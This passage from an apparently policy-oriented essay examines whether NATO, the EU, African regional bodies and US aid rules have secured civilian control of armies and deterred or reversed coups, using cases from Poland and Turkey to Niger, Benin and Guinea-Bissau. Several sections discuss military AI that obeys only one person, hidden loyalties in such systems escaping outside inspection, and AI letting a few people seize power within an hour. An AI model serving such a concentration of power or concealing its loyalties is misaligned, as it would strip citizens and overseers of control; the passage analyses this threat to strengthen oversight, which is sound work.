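Pevehouse disagrees with Poast and Urpelainen partly because they studied different organisations. Pevehouse's claim is about regional organisations, particularly highly democratic ones. Poast and Urpelainen's main model gives a body that manages trade in a single commodity the same weight as a military alliance. They wanted to run it separately for organisations made up mostly of democracies, but new democracies had joined too few of these for the method to work. Their result therefore provides little evidence on whether a small group of committed democracies could deter a coup.

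They also disagree about what worries a coup plotter. Poast and Urpelainen expect plotters to worry about the state's response, crowds in the streets and the reaction of foreign powers, and to pay little attention to a condemnation from an organisation that cannot send troops. Pevehouse would presumably answer that foreign powers often react through organisations. A plotter has reason to care whether shared membership makes trading partners more likely to cut the country off, but little reason to care whether they do it separately or by a joint vote. In the earlier deterrence model, the chance that outsiders actually impose a penalty is *q*. None of these studies measures it, though research on sanctions after coups comes closer.

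Help with building institutions is different because it has to arrive long before anyone tries to seize power. Poast and Urpelainen cite a study by Ethan Kapstein and Nathan Converse which found that 70 per cent of new democracies with weak limits on the executive suffered a reversal, compared with 40 per cent of those with strong limits. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that such help might be most useful when it strengthens legislatures, courts and other bodies that can block a president's actions. Accountable civilian control also requires these bodies.

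A capable legislature may protect against the danger from military AI better than the threat of punishment in court, because it could act much earlier. It could refuse to fund a system that obeys only one person, or demand to know whom a system obeys before the army comes to depend on it. An organisation that trains legislators and auditors could make these checks more likely without having to confront a plotter.

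Timing is the main obstacle. The democracies in Poast and Urpelainen's data had been democratic for 23 years on average, and many were still vulnerable. Armies can adopt AI in far less time, as the Pentagon has done. If an international organisation starts training a country's defence auditors only after the army has widely adopted AI, it will probably be too late to influence the most important purchases.

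## Did joining NATO and the EU put armies under civilian control?

The formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe are probably the most favourable test of outside influence on armies. Their governments badly wanted to join NATO and the European Union, either organisation could refuse them, and the process took years, long enough to rebuild a defence ministry. Poast and Urpelainen counted memberships of every kind, but in these countries NATO made demands about the army itself.

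### What applicants had to do

President Bill Clinton said that countries "with militaries unchecked by civilian control" need not apply to NATO, a line quoted at the front of a study of Central European armies by the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US defence research centre. NATO's official texts were vaguer. The 1995 *Study on NATO Enlargement* included civilian and democratic control of the military among the reforms NATO hoped to encourage. Under the Membership Action Plan, which NATO created in 1999 to prepare applicants for entry, it expected them "to establish appropriate democratic and civilian control of their armed forces".

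*Democratically consolidated, externally threatened, and NATO aligned* (Pion-Berlin, Acácio and Ivey, 2019) points out that the Plan did not define appropriate control in any detail. It never specified how to organise a defence ministry, whether civilians should lead it, how many should work there or what they should know. Defence analysts in the 1990s set more specific standards: a clear division of authority between president and government, a parliament that controlled the defence budget through committees with expert staff, and a civilian ministry that oversaw the general staff in peacetime. Most of the leading applicants did not yet meet those standards.

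Poland's army was not under civilian control in 1994, five years before the country joined NATO. Transitions' *NATO Expansion* described a General Staff still independent of the defence minister, a highly politicised army and no constitution that clearly divided powers between president and government. In September 1994, at a dinner with President Lech Wałęsa, senior officers declared that they had no confidence in the defence minister.

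Under the Plan, NATO checked applicants' progress mainly through meetings. According to a NATO fact sheet, applicants received planning targets for their forces and attended annual meetings, and the alliance's foreign and defence ministers considered their progress each year. There was no checklist, and finishing the programme did not guarantee an invitation, which all members had to agree on case by case. *Growing Strong, Growing Apart* (2024), a book on democracy and NATO enlargement, explains that in the last stage the candidate sends NATO's secretary-general a timetable for its remaining reforms, and every member state must then ratify its entry.

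Every member had a veto over new admissions, but could use it for reasons that had nothing to do with civilian control. Turkey, for example, held up Sweden's entry into NATO over Swedish support for Kurdish groups.

The EU addressed civilian control less directly. In 1993 its leaders agreed that candidates must have stable institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law and human rights. They set no detailed standard for defence ministries because defence remained largely a national matter. But the European Commission reported regularly on each candidate and could criticise an army's political role, as it did with Turkey.

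### Did the prospect of membership change anything?

Reiter (2001), in *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy*, argued that the historical record during and after the Cold War did not establish a correlation between NATO membership and the spread of democracy. He also thought the costs and risks of admitting more members, including worse relations with Russia, greatly exceeded the possible benefits.

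Joining NATO did not always make a country democratic during the Cold War. Portugal was a founding member under a dictatorship that lasted until the mid-1970s, and Greece remained a member throughout its years of military rule. According to the Journal of Democracy article that recounts these cases, the alliance still helped democracy return, because collective security made a communist takeover less of a threat. That may be right, but the help would have come from military protection, which NATO did not make conditional on how a member governed its army.

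Reiter's test could also miss NATO's effect on countries that reform in order to be let in, because they reform before they become members. When members are compared with non-members, a reformed applicant could even look like evidence that countries can reform without NATO.

Epstein (2005), in *Nato Enlargement and the Spread of Democracy*, took the other side, using evidence of how authority over the army changed inside particular countries, above all Poland. In a later article, *When Legacies Meet Policies*, she argues that partition and foreign occupation had left Poland with no tradition of democratically accountable control over the army, and that Polish society had long tolerated a good deal of military independence. In her account, NATO's demands clashed with that independence, undermined the consensus behind it and gave civilian politicians an interest in far-reaching oversight.

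In *Why NATO Enlargement Was a Good Idea*, Epstein argues that the region inherited control by the executive from communist rule, with little transparency and few civilians who understood military affairs. She rejects the view that communist rule had already taught these armies to obey civilians. In the 1990s they made their own arms deals and took part in high-level political decisions with little public scrutiny. She credits NATO with moving authority from executives to defence ministries and parliaments, and with training both soldiers and civilians to accept supervision by the media and civil society. In the terms used earlier, she claims that NATO promoted *accountable* civilian control.

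Reiter and Epstein could therefore both be largely right. NATO might do little to make countries democratic but still change how democracies that want to join run their armies. But Epstein's evidence from Poland doesn't establish what would have happened without NATO. Polish politicians had their own reasons to end the quarrel between president and government, and in 1997 they adopted a constitution that placed the armed forces under civil and democratic control. The Membership Action Plan could not have caused these changes, because it began in spring 1999, after Poland had joined NATO in March.

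In *Correspondence* (Waterman, Zagorcheva and Reiter, 2001), Reiter and two of his critics debated whether NATO should keep admitting members. Dessie Zagorcheva argued that NATO had helped to direct reform and make it easier, and developed this argument further in *NATO Enlargement and Security in the Balkans* (2012). Realists, who think that international institutions have little influence, reply that Eastern European governments would have carried out any reform that served their interests. Zagorcheva agrees that many leaders wanted the reforms, but says they needed outside help to persuade voters. For instance, cutting the armed forces in Bulgaria and Romania put thousands of people out of work, and the promise of membership gave governments something to offer voters in return.

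This plausibly explains how a promise from abroad can matter even to a willing government. But the example is about the size of an army, and a smaller army is not necessarily under civilian control. Barany, in *Europe Moves Eastward*, credits NATO with helping to shape specific military and security policies, which is more relevant to civilian control. Blackwell (2004), in *Civil-military relations in Central and Eastern Europe and integration with NATO*, accepts that the alliance led in providing assistance, but argues that it was not equipped to support the deeper changes in civil society that democratic oversight needs.

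### Separating NATO from the EU

Even if outside pressure worked, it is hard to tell whether it came from NATO or the EU. Zagorcheva admits that most of the applicants were also trying to join the EU and had to meet similar conditions for both. Of the seven countries that joined NATO in March 2004, five joined the EU about five weeks later.

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of NATO and the EU statistically, using the countries that entered the Membership Action Plan in 1999. They compared the democracy scores of countries that were only EU applicants, only NATO members, or members of both, and controlled for whether each country bordered Russia. One version used ordered probit, a method for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. Its coefficients, which are not points on the democracy scale, were 0.47 for countries that were only EU applicants and 1.65 for members of both,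 so both groups tended to have higher scores. The coefficient for countries that were only in NATO was −1.01, and its negative sign suggests that NATO membership without the EU did not go with more democracy.

Very few countries can have been in NATO but not the EU, however, so that estimate may largely reflect the problems of one or two of them. Every effect also shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers reran their main analysis and allowed for each country's previous score, and the estimate for joint membership turned negative. This is a demanding test, because democracy changes slowly and last year's score already explains most of this year's. Still, the positive result may simply mean that the more democratic countries got into both organisations. The scores also measure democracy in general, so they don't directly test Epstein's claim about control of the army.

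The selection problem changed as NATO grew. *Growing Strong, Growing Apart* finds that more democratic post-communist countries were more likely to join, but that NATO lowered its standard over time. The countries that joined in 1999 scored relatively well on democracy, while Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia, which joined between 2009 and 2020, did not reach the same standard. The book attributes this to "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gets used to breaking its own rules. It argues that NATO officials wanted enlargement to continue and were running out of strong democracies to admit.

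Member governments also had their own reasons for admitting countries. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson recount in *Evaluating NATO enlargement* (2020) that Clinton saw enlargement partly as a way to anchor the American presence in Europe, and that both US parties hoped to win over voters of Eastern European descent. An applicant that knew this could reasonably doubt that a weak defence ministry would keep it out. The best evidence for the Western Balkans is consistent with NATO having a limited effect. Kříž and Stixová conclude in *Does NATO Enlargement Spread Democracy?* that NATO helped to stabilise democracy in the candidate countries, which still had something to gain by complying.

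### Civilian ministers without civilian experts

Pion-Berlin and colleagues studied the defence ministries of five democracies where theory suggests civilian control should be strong. Israel, India and Taiwan face serious external threats, which some scholars expect to unite soldiers behind their governments, and Spain and Poland belong to NATO. The researchers collected biographical data on the people in leading posts, surveyed country experts, and compared the results with those for the United States, Britain and France.

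They asked six questions about each ministry. Does it sit in a single chain of command? Is the minister a civilian? Do civilians hold most of the leading posts? Does the ministry plan defence? Do its civilians give the armed forces strategic guidance? Do those civilians have enough education in defence to do so? The table shows how many answers were yes and what share of the leading posts civilians hold. Retired officers count as military.

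| | Civilian share of all leading posts | Share excluding posts reserved for officers | Positive answers (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 29% | 29% | 1 |
| India | 72% | 89% | 3 |
| Taiwan | 18% | 29% | 2 |
| Spain | 20% | 50% | 3 |
| Poland | 46% | 68% | 1 |
| United States | 47% | 67% | 5 |
| Britain | 70% | 100% | 6 |
| France | 54% | 90% | 6 |

The number of civilians is a poor guide to what they can do. Poland has about the same civilian share as the United States, but some experts believe many of the Polish civilians are retired officers. India has far more civilians than either, but they are general administrators who passed tests in English, mathematics and general ability, and they let the armed forces write their own plans. All five countries failed the questions about guidance and education, which all three comparison countries passed.

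Poland also kept part of its earlier problem after joining NATO. The president had one line of authority over the armed forces and the prime minister had another, through the defence minister, so the military could play the two against each other. The General Staff did the military planning, and the armed forces often barred civilians in the ministry from seeing important data. Spain, which joined NATO in 1982, had appointed only civilian defence ministers since its transition to democracy, but officers held at least ten leading posts open to civilians, including deputy minister.

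Pion-Berlin and colleagues suspect that NATO may have widened the gap. The alliance prioritizes military readiness, so new members sent their officers to courses, including NATO's own, and had less reason to train civilians. As officers learned more than the civilians did, governments delegated more of the ministry's work to them and found it harder to take back. This explanation is tentative because the study has no comparable figures from before Spain and Poland joined, so it cannot show whether their ministries improved or declined. It also leaves out parliamentary defence committees and control of the budget, where Epstein expects to find some of NATO's influence. The study does show that a country can belong to NATO for decades without acquiring the civilian expertise that effective control requires.

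That expertise would matter even more for judging AI systems. A civilian minister can sign the contract for a targeting system even if no civilian official understands the test results. To control the system, civilians would have to know who can change its instructions, when it will refuse an order and how it behaved in exercises. The army or the supplier may hold all the records showing this, much as the Polish armed forces held the data their ministry needed for planning. The company that built the model may also know more than the officers, so civilians would depend on two better-informed parties instead of one. Weak ministries have not led to coups in Israel or India, and the more likely danger is a gradual loss of control. An entry condition meant to prevent this would have to specify which civilians can see the records and what training they need, because almost any arrangement could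 meet a requirement for "appropriate" control.

### Turkey, inside one organisation and outside the other

Turkey joined NATO in 1952, and its army overthrew an elected government eight years later. In 1971 the generals issued a memorandum that forced another government to resign, and in 1980 they seized power again. The Cato Institute's *A Grave Threat to the NATO Alliance (And It's Not Russia's Military)* describes the military as the decisive power broker in Turkish politics throughout the Cold War. Turkey remained in NATO because its allies mainly wanted its help against the Soviet Union.

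Much of the Turkish army's influence was legal. The National Security Council consisted of the president, the prime minister, a few ministers, the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the armed services. The 1982 constitution, written under military rule, required the cabinet to give priority to the council's decisions. In February 1997 the generals used a council meeting to press a list of demands on Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist, and he resigned that June. The generals did not have to use troops to seize power, so a rule that applied only to coups might not have covered what they did.

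The EU accepted Turkey as a candidate in December 1999, and reforms of Turkey's National Security Council followed. In October 2001 parliament amended the constitution to increase the number of civilians on the council and make its decisions purely advisory. In August 2003 it stripped the council's secretariat of its executive powers and allowed civilians to serve as secretary-general, a post until then reserved for a military officer. The first civilian took over in 2004. Parliament also removed the military's representatives from the boards that supervised broadcasting and universities, and reduced the secrecy around military spending.

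EU candidacy apparently brought this about within a few years, after half a century of NATO membership had not. The timing is persuasive, but the EU also had powerful allies inside Turkey. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, which came to power in 2002, had grown out of the movement that the generals forced from office in 1997, so it had strong reason to weaken them. EU candidacy helped the party present the reforms as a step towards Europe. That was awkward for the generals, who saw themselves as guardians of Turkey's Western orientation.

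Turkey's prospects of joining the EU then faded. Negotiations opened in October 2005, but in December 2006 the EU suspended work on eight of the 35 policy chapters because Turkey would not open its ports to ships from Cyprus. The leaders of France and Germany openly opposed full membership. The struggle over the army continued in the courts, where from 2007 prosecutors brought a series of cases against hundreds of officers accused of plotting coups. Courts later overturned many of the convictions after doubts arose about the evidence, some of which was forged. The trials weakened the old military leadership, but the courts that held them were not functioning properly.

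Turkey had been in NATO for 64 years and an EU candidate for more than 16 when a group of officers attempted a coup on 15 July 2016. They sent tanks into the streets, bombed the parliament and tried to capture President Erdoğan. Most of the army did not join them, police and crowds resisted, and the attempt had collapsed by the next day. More than 240 people died resisting it.

The council reforms may have been useful even though they did not prevent the attempt. They had taken away the army's legal means of directing a government, and they may have made senior officers less willing to join a coup, although this effect on officers is hard to establish. But they could do little about officers who hid their intentions. The government blamed the attempt on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, saying they had secretly infiltrated the armed forces. Gülen denied involvement. If the government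 was right, the reforms had changed the army's formal role without removing a secret loyalty within it. An outside body that inspected only a country's laws and ministries could similarly miss a secret loyalty in military AI.

### Leverage before and after entry

The Turkish case suggests that a reward loses its force when the candidate stops expecting to receive it. Let *B* be the value of membership to a government, *C* the political cost of a reform, and *d* the amount by which the reform raises the chance of being admitted. If membership is the only reason to reform, the government will do so when

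*dB* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values membership at 100 and the loss from putting the general staff under a civilian minister at 20. The reform is worthwhile if it raises the chance of admission by more than 20 percentage points. If existing members seem likely to refuse the candidate whatever it does, or to admit it whatever it does, reform barely changes its chances, and making membership more valuable does little to encourage reform. Turkey's EU bid after 2006 was close to the first situation, and some later applicants to NATO may have been close to the second.

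Once a country has joined, *d* is zero because there is nothing left to earn. Any outside incentive must then come from the threat of a penalty for reversing the reforms. Pion-Berlin and colleagues note that NATO has no provision for sanctioning or expelling a member that neglects civilian control. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after the other members agree unanimously that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values.

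Reforms can outlast the incentive that prompted them if somebody in the country depends on them. A parliamentary committee with its own budget and staff will probably resist attempts to abolish it, but a government can easily drop a promise to train civilian experts after entry. An organisation that wanted its conditions to last would therefore require such bodies to be working before it admitted a country, and would keep paying for expert staff afterwards.

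Military AI makes this harder, because an army can replace or retrain its systems many times after its country joins. A check at entry would cover only the systems in use at the time. Entry conditions also don't bind existing members, including the United States, which helped found NATO in 1949 and whose armed forces have adopted AI quickly.

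## Do anti-coup rules and sanctions deter or reverse coups?

NATO and the EU could refuse to admit a country until it reformed. Most organisations cannot do this because the countries whose armies worry them are already members, so they threaten penalties instead. States in Africa and the Americas have agreed to suspend from their regional organisations any member whose elected government falls to a coup, and US law cuts off much of the US aid to such a country. These rules could discourage officers from attempting a coup, help to defeat an attempt within hours, or influence what officers do once they hold power. An organisation's effectiveness may differ greatly across these three tasks.

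### What triggers the rules, and who decides

Africa's anti-coup rules began with the Organization of African Unity's *Lome Declaration* (2000). Its successor, the African Union, expanded them in the *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* (2007). The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) set its own rules in *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001), and the Organization of American States (OAS) set rules for the Americas in the *Inter-American Democratic Charter* (2001). The US coup-related aid restriction, section 7008 of the annual foreign aid legislation, dates from the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) gives its text and history.

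| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lomé Declaration | A coup, mercenary intervention or rebel takeover against a democratically elected government, or an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing an election | The organisation's chairman and secretary-general condemn it, then a committee of member states meets | Suspension from policy bodies, with targeted sanctions after six months |
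| African Charter | The same four events, plus constitutional changes that infringe the principles of democratic change of government | The Peace and Security Council, once diplomacy has failed | Immediate suspension, with trials and economic measures possible |
| ECOWAS protocol | An abrupt end to democracy "by any means", or massive human rights violations | The heads of state, who "may" impose sanctions | No support for the country's candidates for international posts, no meetings held there, suspension from decision-making |
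| Inter-American Charter | An unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order | Two-thirds of member states, once diplomacy has failed | Immediate suspension |
| US section 7008 | A coup in which the military plays a decisive role and which removes a "duly elected" head of government | In practice, the executive branch | No direct aid to the government, with many exceptions, until an elected one takes office |

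ECOWAS comes closest to requiring civilian control itself. Its protocol puts the armed forces under "legally constituted civilian authorities" and requires those authorities to respect the army's political neutrality. But its sanctions apply only when democracy ends abruptly or the state violates human rights on a massive scale. An army that gradually took over defence policy would break the protocol without triggering sanctions.

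All five rules leave governments to judge whether a coup has happened, and governments can reach different answers about the same event. In June 2009 Honduran soldiers arrested President Manuel Zelaya and flew him out of the country. The OAS suspended Honduras six days later. The US State Department called the event a "coup d'état". It did not call it a "military coup", the phrase then used in the title of the American provision, because the legislature and courts had endorsed the army's actions. The department suspended aid anyway, but without a legal finding it could restart some programmes when it chose.

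The Congressional Research Service describes six more cases, from 2010 to 2021, in which the United States did not invoke the rule. The law doesn't define "duly elected", and American officials decided that Niger's president no longer qualified in 2010 because he had unlawfully extended his rule. They called the pressure that removed Burkina Faso's president in 2014 a "popular uprising". After Egypt's army deposed an elected president in 2013, the State Department never issued a determination, and the law set no deadline for one. We can't infer from these examples how often the United States enforces the rule, but they give plotters some reason to expect leniency if their country is important or the facts are unclear.

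Daniela Donno's *Who Is Punished?* (2010), a study of how regional organisations enforce democratic norms, explains why this might happen. She argues that members' geopolitical interests and uncertainty about whether a violation occurred both hinder enforcement. Election observers can reduce the uncertainty, but they can't change a country's strategic importance. The chance of a penalty, *q* in the earlier deterrence model, therefore varies by country and may be lowest for armies that powerful states want as partners.

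### Have the rules made coups rarer?

Two studies suggest that anti-coup rules deterred coups, at least for a time. Jacob Wobig's *Defending Democracy with International Law* (2015) found fewer coup attempts in countries covered by clauses that commit regional organisations to punishing unconstitutional changes of government. Jonathan Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel made the first quantitative assessment of the African Union's efforts against coups in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014* (2016), and concluded that the Union was a meaningful deterrent.

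The effect of Africa's anti-coup rules is hard to isolate because coups there had already become less common before the Lomé Declaration. The Cold War had ended, the superpowers had less reason to protect friendly officers, and many countries had started holding competitive elections. Researchers can control for some of these changes, but they can't observe Africa after 2000 without the rules. Governments may also have been more willing to ban coups once coups were becoming rare.

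Coups are also too rare for a modest effect to be obvious. allAfrica's *Africa's Power Grabs Are Rising*, in which researchers summarise their own study, counts 20 coups in Africa between 2001 and 2022. Suppose the rules prevented one coup in five, so that there would have been 25 without them. A count of that size would often vary by about five (the square root of 25) even if the underlying risk never changed, so the rules' effect would be very hard to tell from chance.

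Neither study covers the wave of coups that began in Mali in August 2020. Elimian (2026), in *US relations with junta-run African governments*, counts ten successful African coups in the 2020s up to early March 2026, or about 1.6 a year, compared with about 0.9 a year in the earlier count. The periods overlap and the definitions may differ, but the increase is clear enough. The rules were in force throughout, so any deterrence they provided was not enough to prevent the wave.

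The earlier findings could still be right, since a threat can deter people for years and then stop working. When General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the head of Niger's presidential guard, was considering a coup in 2023, he could see that the officers who had taken power in Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso still held it. The wording of the Lomé Declaration had not changed since 2000, but there was now plenty of evidence that people who ignored it could stay in power.

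Plotters may also have responded to the rules by making their coups look legal. In Zimbabwe in 2017, the army took over key facilities and pressed President Robert Mugabe to resign, which he did after the ruling party removed him as its leader. The United States never called it a coup. Madagascar's army had less success with a similar approach in October 2025. After weeks of protests over water and power cuts, an elite unit called CAPSAT sided with the protesters, parliament impeached President Andry Rajoelina, and the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, took power. The constitutional court endorsed him, but the African Union suspended Madagascar the next day. He was sworn in as president that week.

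### Force that arrives in time

Outsiders have a better chance of stopping a seizure of power while it is still happening, and three West African crises suggest when they can do so.

Ginsburg recounts in *Democracies and International Law* that Yahya Jammeh took power in The Gambia in a 1994 coup and then won four elections by implausibly widening margins. He lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow and at first conceded, but rejected the result on 9 December. That made him an incumbent refusing to leave, the last of the four events that the Lomé Declaration treats as unconstitutional changes of government. ECOWAS sent presidents to negotiate with him and warned that it would use force if he stayed after his term ended on 19 January 2017.

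Barrow took the oath that day in the Gambian embassy in Senegal. The UN Security Council supported ECOWAS's efforts, though it called for political means first and did not explicitly authorise force. Troops led by Senegal crossed the border within hours, then paused for one more round of talks. The Gambian army chief had already said his soldiers would not fight over a political dispute. Jammeh left the country on 21 January.

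The conditions were unusually good. The Gambia is a small country with a small army, and Senegal surrounds it on every side except the coast. The elected president was outside Jammeh's reach and could ask for help. Most importantly, ECOWAS had 41 days between Jammeh's announcement and the end of his term, which was enough time to negotiate, assemble troops and let Gambian officers consider whether to fight them.

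In Niger, Tchiani's guards detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. The army command backed them the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. On 30 July ECOWAS gave the plotters a week to reinstate Bazoum or face measures that might include force. It closed borders and froze assets, and Nigeria cut off electricity. These measures were already much harsher than the penalties in the 2001 protocol.

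Mali and Burkina Faso, also under military rule, said they would treat an intervention in Niger as a declaration of war on them. Nigeria would have had to supply many of the troops, and its Senate urged President Bola Tinubu to look for a political solution. The deadline passed on 6 August. Four days later ECOWAS ordered its standby force to prepare, but the force never entered Niger. Bazoum was still in detention three years later, according to New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026).

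ECOWAS may well have been right not to invade. An invasion would have meant war in a country more than twice the size of France, and it might have killed the captive president it was meant to rescue. But ECOWAS should not have set a public deadline before its members had agreed on what to do when it passed. Future coup plotters in West Africa now have a reason to discount the next ultimatum.

Events in Benin went much faster. On 7 December 2025, soldiers appeared on state television and announced they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops resisted and Talon stayed free, so his government could ask Nigeria for help. Nigerian aircraft struck the plotters that day, and ECOWAS ordered troops from its standby force to deploy. By evening Talon was on television saying the situation was under control.

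Benin's own soldiers had done much to stop the coup, which might have failed even without the Nigerian aircraft. But Nigeria's help arrived while it could still affect the outcome. Nigeria had forces nearby and an invitation from a president still in office, and it was supporting people who were already resisting. In Niger, the president was captive and the army had sided with the coup before ECOWAS issued its first ultimatum.

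Quick help from foreign troops stationed nearby can also protect a ruler who took power in a coup. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought the forces of Niger's junta leader, Tchiani, in the capital for several hours, according to allAfrica's *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (2026). The junta put down the mutiny with help from its Russian paramilitary allies. New Vision reports that the head of the African Union Commission condemned the attempt to take power by force. The Lomé Declaration, however, forbids coups only against democratically elected governments.

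### Bargaining with the winners

After a coup succeeds, outsiders can still try to influence how long its leaders rule and how they leave. They seem to have done this fairly well after the Cold War. *Coups and Democracy* (Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans, 2014) found that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rule, whereas most later ones were followed by competitive elections. The countries that depended most on Western aid held elections first, as one would expect if donors were applying pressure. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Clayton Thyne and colleagues, 2018) linked hostile foreign reactions to shorter rule by coup governments.

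The second finding can be read in more than one way. Foreign governments may condemn coups most strongly when the new ruler already looks weak, because they risk little by offending someone who will soon be gone. An election also doesn't necessarily restore accountable civilian control. The African Union charter bars the perpetrators of a coup from standing in the elections held to restore democracy, presumably to stop them from using those elections to keep power. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who led Gabon's 2023 coup, stood anyway in April 2025 and won easily. The African Union readmitted Gabon, and the United States lifted its aid restriction. Mamady Doumbouya, who led the 2021 coup in Guinea, won his own election that December.

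ECOWAS gave up its main means of pressure on Mali's military rulers in return for a promise of elections, before they had done anything that was hard to undo. It had closed borders with Mali and frozen its assets in January 2022, after the rulers proposed staying in power for up to five more years. It lifted these sanctions that July, when they agreed to hold elections by early 2024. They then postponed the elections indefinitely, and in 2025 gave their leader, Assimi Goïta, a renewable five-year term without an election.

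Guinea-Bissau has followed a similar path. On 26 November 2025, three days after a presidential election that both main candidates claimed to have won, officers announced that they had "total control" of the country, according to Stratfor's *Army Officers Say They Have Taken Control After President's Arrest* (2025). The African Union and ECOWAS suspended Guinea-Bissau within days. The junta promised elections for 6 December 2026, but shortly before that date it postponed them to 26 November 2028, blaming technical and financial problems. Both organisations expressed "deep concern", according to allAfrica's *Report des élections*. The African Union's demands include a timetable with verifiable steps and the release of political prisoners held without trial, according to Europa Press' *La UA lamenta el retraso electoral en Guinea Bissau*.

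The new date is exactly three years after the coup. The Lomé Declaration gives plotters six months to restore constitutional order, then provides for targeted sanctions such as visa bans and trade restrictions, but the demands of December 2026 came with no new penalty.

### Leaving the organisation

ECOWAS put more pressure on the juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger than the African Union did, and all three juntas pulled their countries out of the bloc. They formed their own alliance in September 2023 and announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. A month later ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, partly in the hope of keeping all three countries as members. The withdrawal still took effect in January 2025, after the year's notice that ECOWAS rules require.

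A one-year notice period gives a government enough time to reconsider a decision made in anger, but it offers little protection against a government that expects to be in power for many years. The military rulers who gave notice were still in office when the year ended, and the provision had delayed their withdrawal without adding much of a penalty.

In a newspaper column, *Can We Quench the Fire That Might Start in Mali?*, Ishiekwene (2026) writes that the three countries that left ECOWAS made up about 15 per cent of its population and 7 per cent of its output, and blames regional sanctions for a fall of about 40 per cent in Niger's budget. The column gives no sources for these figures, and Niger also lost much of its Western aid after the coup, which may explain part of the fall. If the budget figure is roughly right, even a very large economic loss did not get Bazoum released, let alone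 reinstated.

The juntas could bear such losses partly because they had other foreign backers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How China and Russia Have Helped Foment Coups* argues that Russia has helped military rulers with mercenaries and soldiers, and that China has protected them at the United Nations and supported them with aid, arms and trade. The article is more convincing about help after a coup than about who caused one, since officers in Niger and Burkina Faso had many grievances of their own. But help afterwards is enough to weaken a sanction, because a junta that can replace a lost security partner within months has much less to fear from losing one.

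By 2026 the United States was offering help too. In February the Trump administration lifted sanctions on Mali's defence minister and other senior officials accused of ties to Russian mercenaries, according to Semafor's *US eyes rebuilding relations with West African juntas*. It also negotiated an intelligence-sharing deal with Mali. In November the head of US Africa Command told Goïta that the United States was ready to help fight terrorism, according to Diarra's *US Africa Command Chief Offers Mali Help* (2026).

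The US ban on aid after coups was still in effect for Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger in September 2025, and *H.R. 8595*, a US House bill for the 2027 financial year, repeats it. But the ban covers only certain kinds of aid. It exempts some counterterrorism assistance, and since the 2023 financial year the secretary of state has been able to waive it programme by programme on national security grounds. The administration could therefore move much closer to normal relations without asking Congress to repeal the ban.

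Nick Checker, who heads the State Department's Africa bureau, defended the change by saying that lecturing on democratic norms is ineffective in such complex circumstances. Alexander Noyes of the Brookings Institution agreed, in Elimian's article, that Washington should talk to the juntas, but wanted a return to civilian rule to be a condition of real rapprochement or security assistance. He thinks dropping the condition will encourage more takeovers. The record before 2026 supports Checker's view, since pressure had not restored civilian rule in any of the three countries. Noyes's warning concerns officers elsewhere who have not yet decided whether to attempt a coup.

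Those officers will care how long a penalty is likely to last, as well as whether anyone imposes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions do a junta 10 units of damage a year. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that outsiders give up, the sanctions will last ten years on average and do 100 units of damage in total. If the chance is 40 per cent, they will last two and a half years and do only 25. A state that drops its sanctions on one junta therefore gives the next one less reason to fear its threats. ECOWAS faces the same problem as it tries to repair relations with the three countries that left, which it had begun doing by August 2026, according to Africa Confidential's *Trump weighs strikes in the Sahel* (2026). It needs those countries because jihadist groups are advancing across the whole region.

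### When a seizure takes hours

Outsiders who want to defeat a coup have to notice it, agree on a response and get forces there. Call the time these steps take *n*, *a* and *f*, and let *T* be the time before the plotters are too secure to remove without a war. Outside force can help only if

*n* + *a* + *f* < *T*.

In The Gambia, *T* was about six weeks, because Jammeh announced his intentions in advance. In Niger it was roughly a day, because the army command joined the plotters on 27 July. ECOWAS, however, took four days to issue an ultimatum and fifteen to order its force to prepare. In Benin the whole response took less than a day and came while loyal soldiers were still fighting.

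Using AI to replace many of a coup's participants would probably shorten *T*. The outcome of an ordinary coup remains uncertain while units decide which side to support, but there might be no such delay if a few people could direct enough force themselves. The plan would also be harder to detect beforehand, because fewer people could leak it and there would perhaps be no unusual troop movements. Even a response as fast as the one in Benin would be too slow to stop a seizure that was over in an hour.

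Outsiders would also have fewer people to influence if machines replaced some soldiers. The threat to invade The Gambia worked largely because it gave Gambian soldiers a reason not to fight for Jammeh. It would not have deterred machines that obeyed only him. Sanctions could lose force too, because a ruler who needed fewer supporters could stay in power even if more of them turned against him.

None of the African cases involved such technology, and no army could yet carry out a coup this way. Outsiders will also have time to bargain after a coup as long as the ruler needs people to run the country. But they have done badly at this since 2020, so bargaining would be a poor substitute for stopping the attempt.

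The time spent agreeing, *a*, is the easiest of the three delays to shorten. Members of a regional organisation could decide in advance which events would trigger a response, who could order it and which forces would go. A president could also consent to help beforehand, in case plotters captured him before he could ask for it. With such arrangements, ECOWAS might have acted in Niger before the army command chose a side, although it would still have needed troops close enough to get there in a day.

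Acting that fast means deciding who the legitimate ruler is before the facts are clear. In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló announced his own overthrow. PressAfrik's *un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* reports that the opposition and civil society immediately suspected him of arranging the coup to avoid losing the election. He has always denied this. In October 2026, after he announced that he would return and run for president, the junta began removing his allies from the army and government. A standby force with orders to restore the sitting president within hours would have intervened for Embaló, who may have lost the election three days earlier.

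## What do international rules on military AI say about who controls it?

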